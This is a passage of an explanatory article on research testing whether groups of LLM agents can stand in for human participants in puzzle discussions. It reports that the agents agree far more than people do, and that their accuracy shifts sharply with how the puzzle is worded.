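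Each agent stood in for one participant and began with that person's answer from before the discussion. Shao didn't give it the right answer or the other participants' choices. Shao set it up this way because a model left to solve the puzzle itself does much better than most people, which would make the discussion look more useful than it was. The agents could speak or pass in each round. They all used the same DeepSeek model, in either ordinary chat or reasoning mode. Shao fixed the settings using 400 other groups before running the test.

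The agents agreed far more often than people did, but the size of the difference depended on the scoring rule:

| Groups and answers counted | Human groups in full agreement | AI groups, chat mode | AI groups, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups, using each person's last recorded answer | 24% | 86% | 96% |
| 98 groups, using the answers people actually submitted | 52% | 86% | 96% |
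| 45 groups in which everybody posted | 51% | 85% | 96% |

About a fifth of the people never posted, compared with 0.2% of the agents. Under the first rule, a silent person's old answer still counts, so a group can count as divided even if everyone who posted agreed. Counting only people who posted raises the human figure to 57%. This fairer comparison cuts the gap between people and the chat agents from 62 percentage points to about 34, and the gap for the reasoning agents from 72 to about 44. Those gaps are still large enough to make a simulation misleading. Shao chose the fairer comparisons after seeing the results, but the originally planned analysis also showed a large difference.

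The simulation also gave unreliable results on whether groups reach the right answer. In reasoning mode, 84% of the AI groups agreed on the right answer and 12% on a wrong one. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", only 25% agreed on the right answer and 74% agreed on a wrong one. Researchers who each ran a different version would reach opposite conclusions about whether discussion corrects mistakes.

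Much of the agreement arose without discussion. When the agents couldn't see each other's messages, 91% of the groups in reasoning mode still ended up with identical answers. Only 17% of the agents in that mode kept their assigned answer throughout the discussion. An agent playing Ruth might drop her objection no matter how the mediator worded it, and the experiment would then show no harm from softening.

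Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. In a test with only five groups on the ethics of using AI in hiring, Shao found the opposite problem, as the agents held on to their opinions more than people did. Tak and colleagues' results varied between models. Their "drift" rate, the chance of abandoning a right answer, was 12% in groups of one model and 79% in groups of another, compared with 20% for people. Overall, the AI groups followed majorities more often than people did and brought up less of the information that only one member had.

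Both studies used a logic puzzle, and most of the models were small, so other models and tasks may give different results. But a stronger model isn't necessarily a better stand-in, because it may make hardly any mistakes for a mediator to affect. Tak and colleagues report that groups of GPT-5 agents ended with an average score of 98%.
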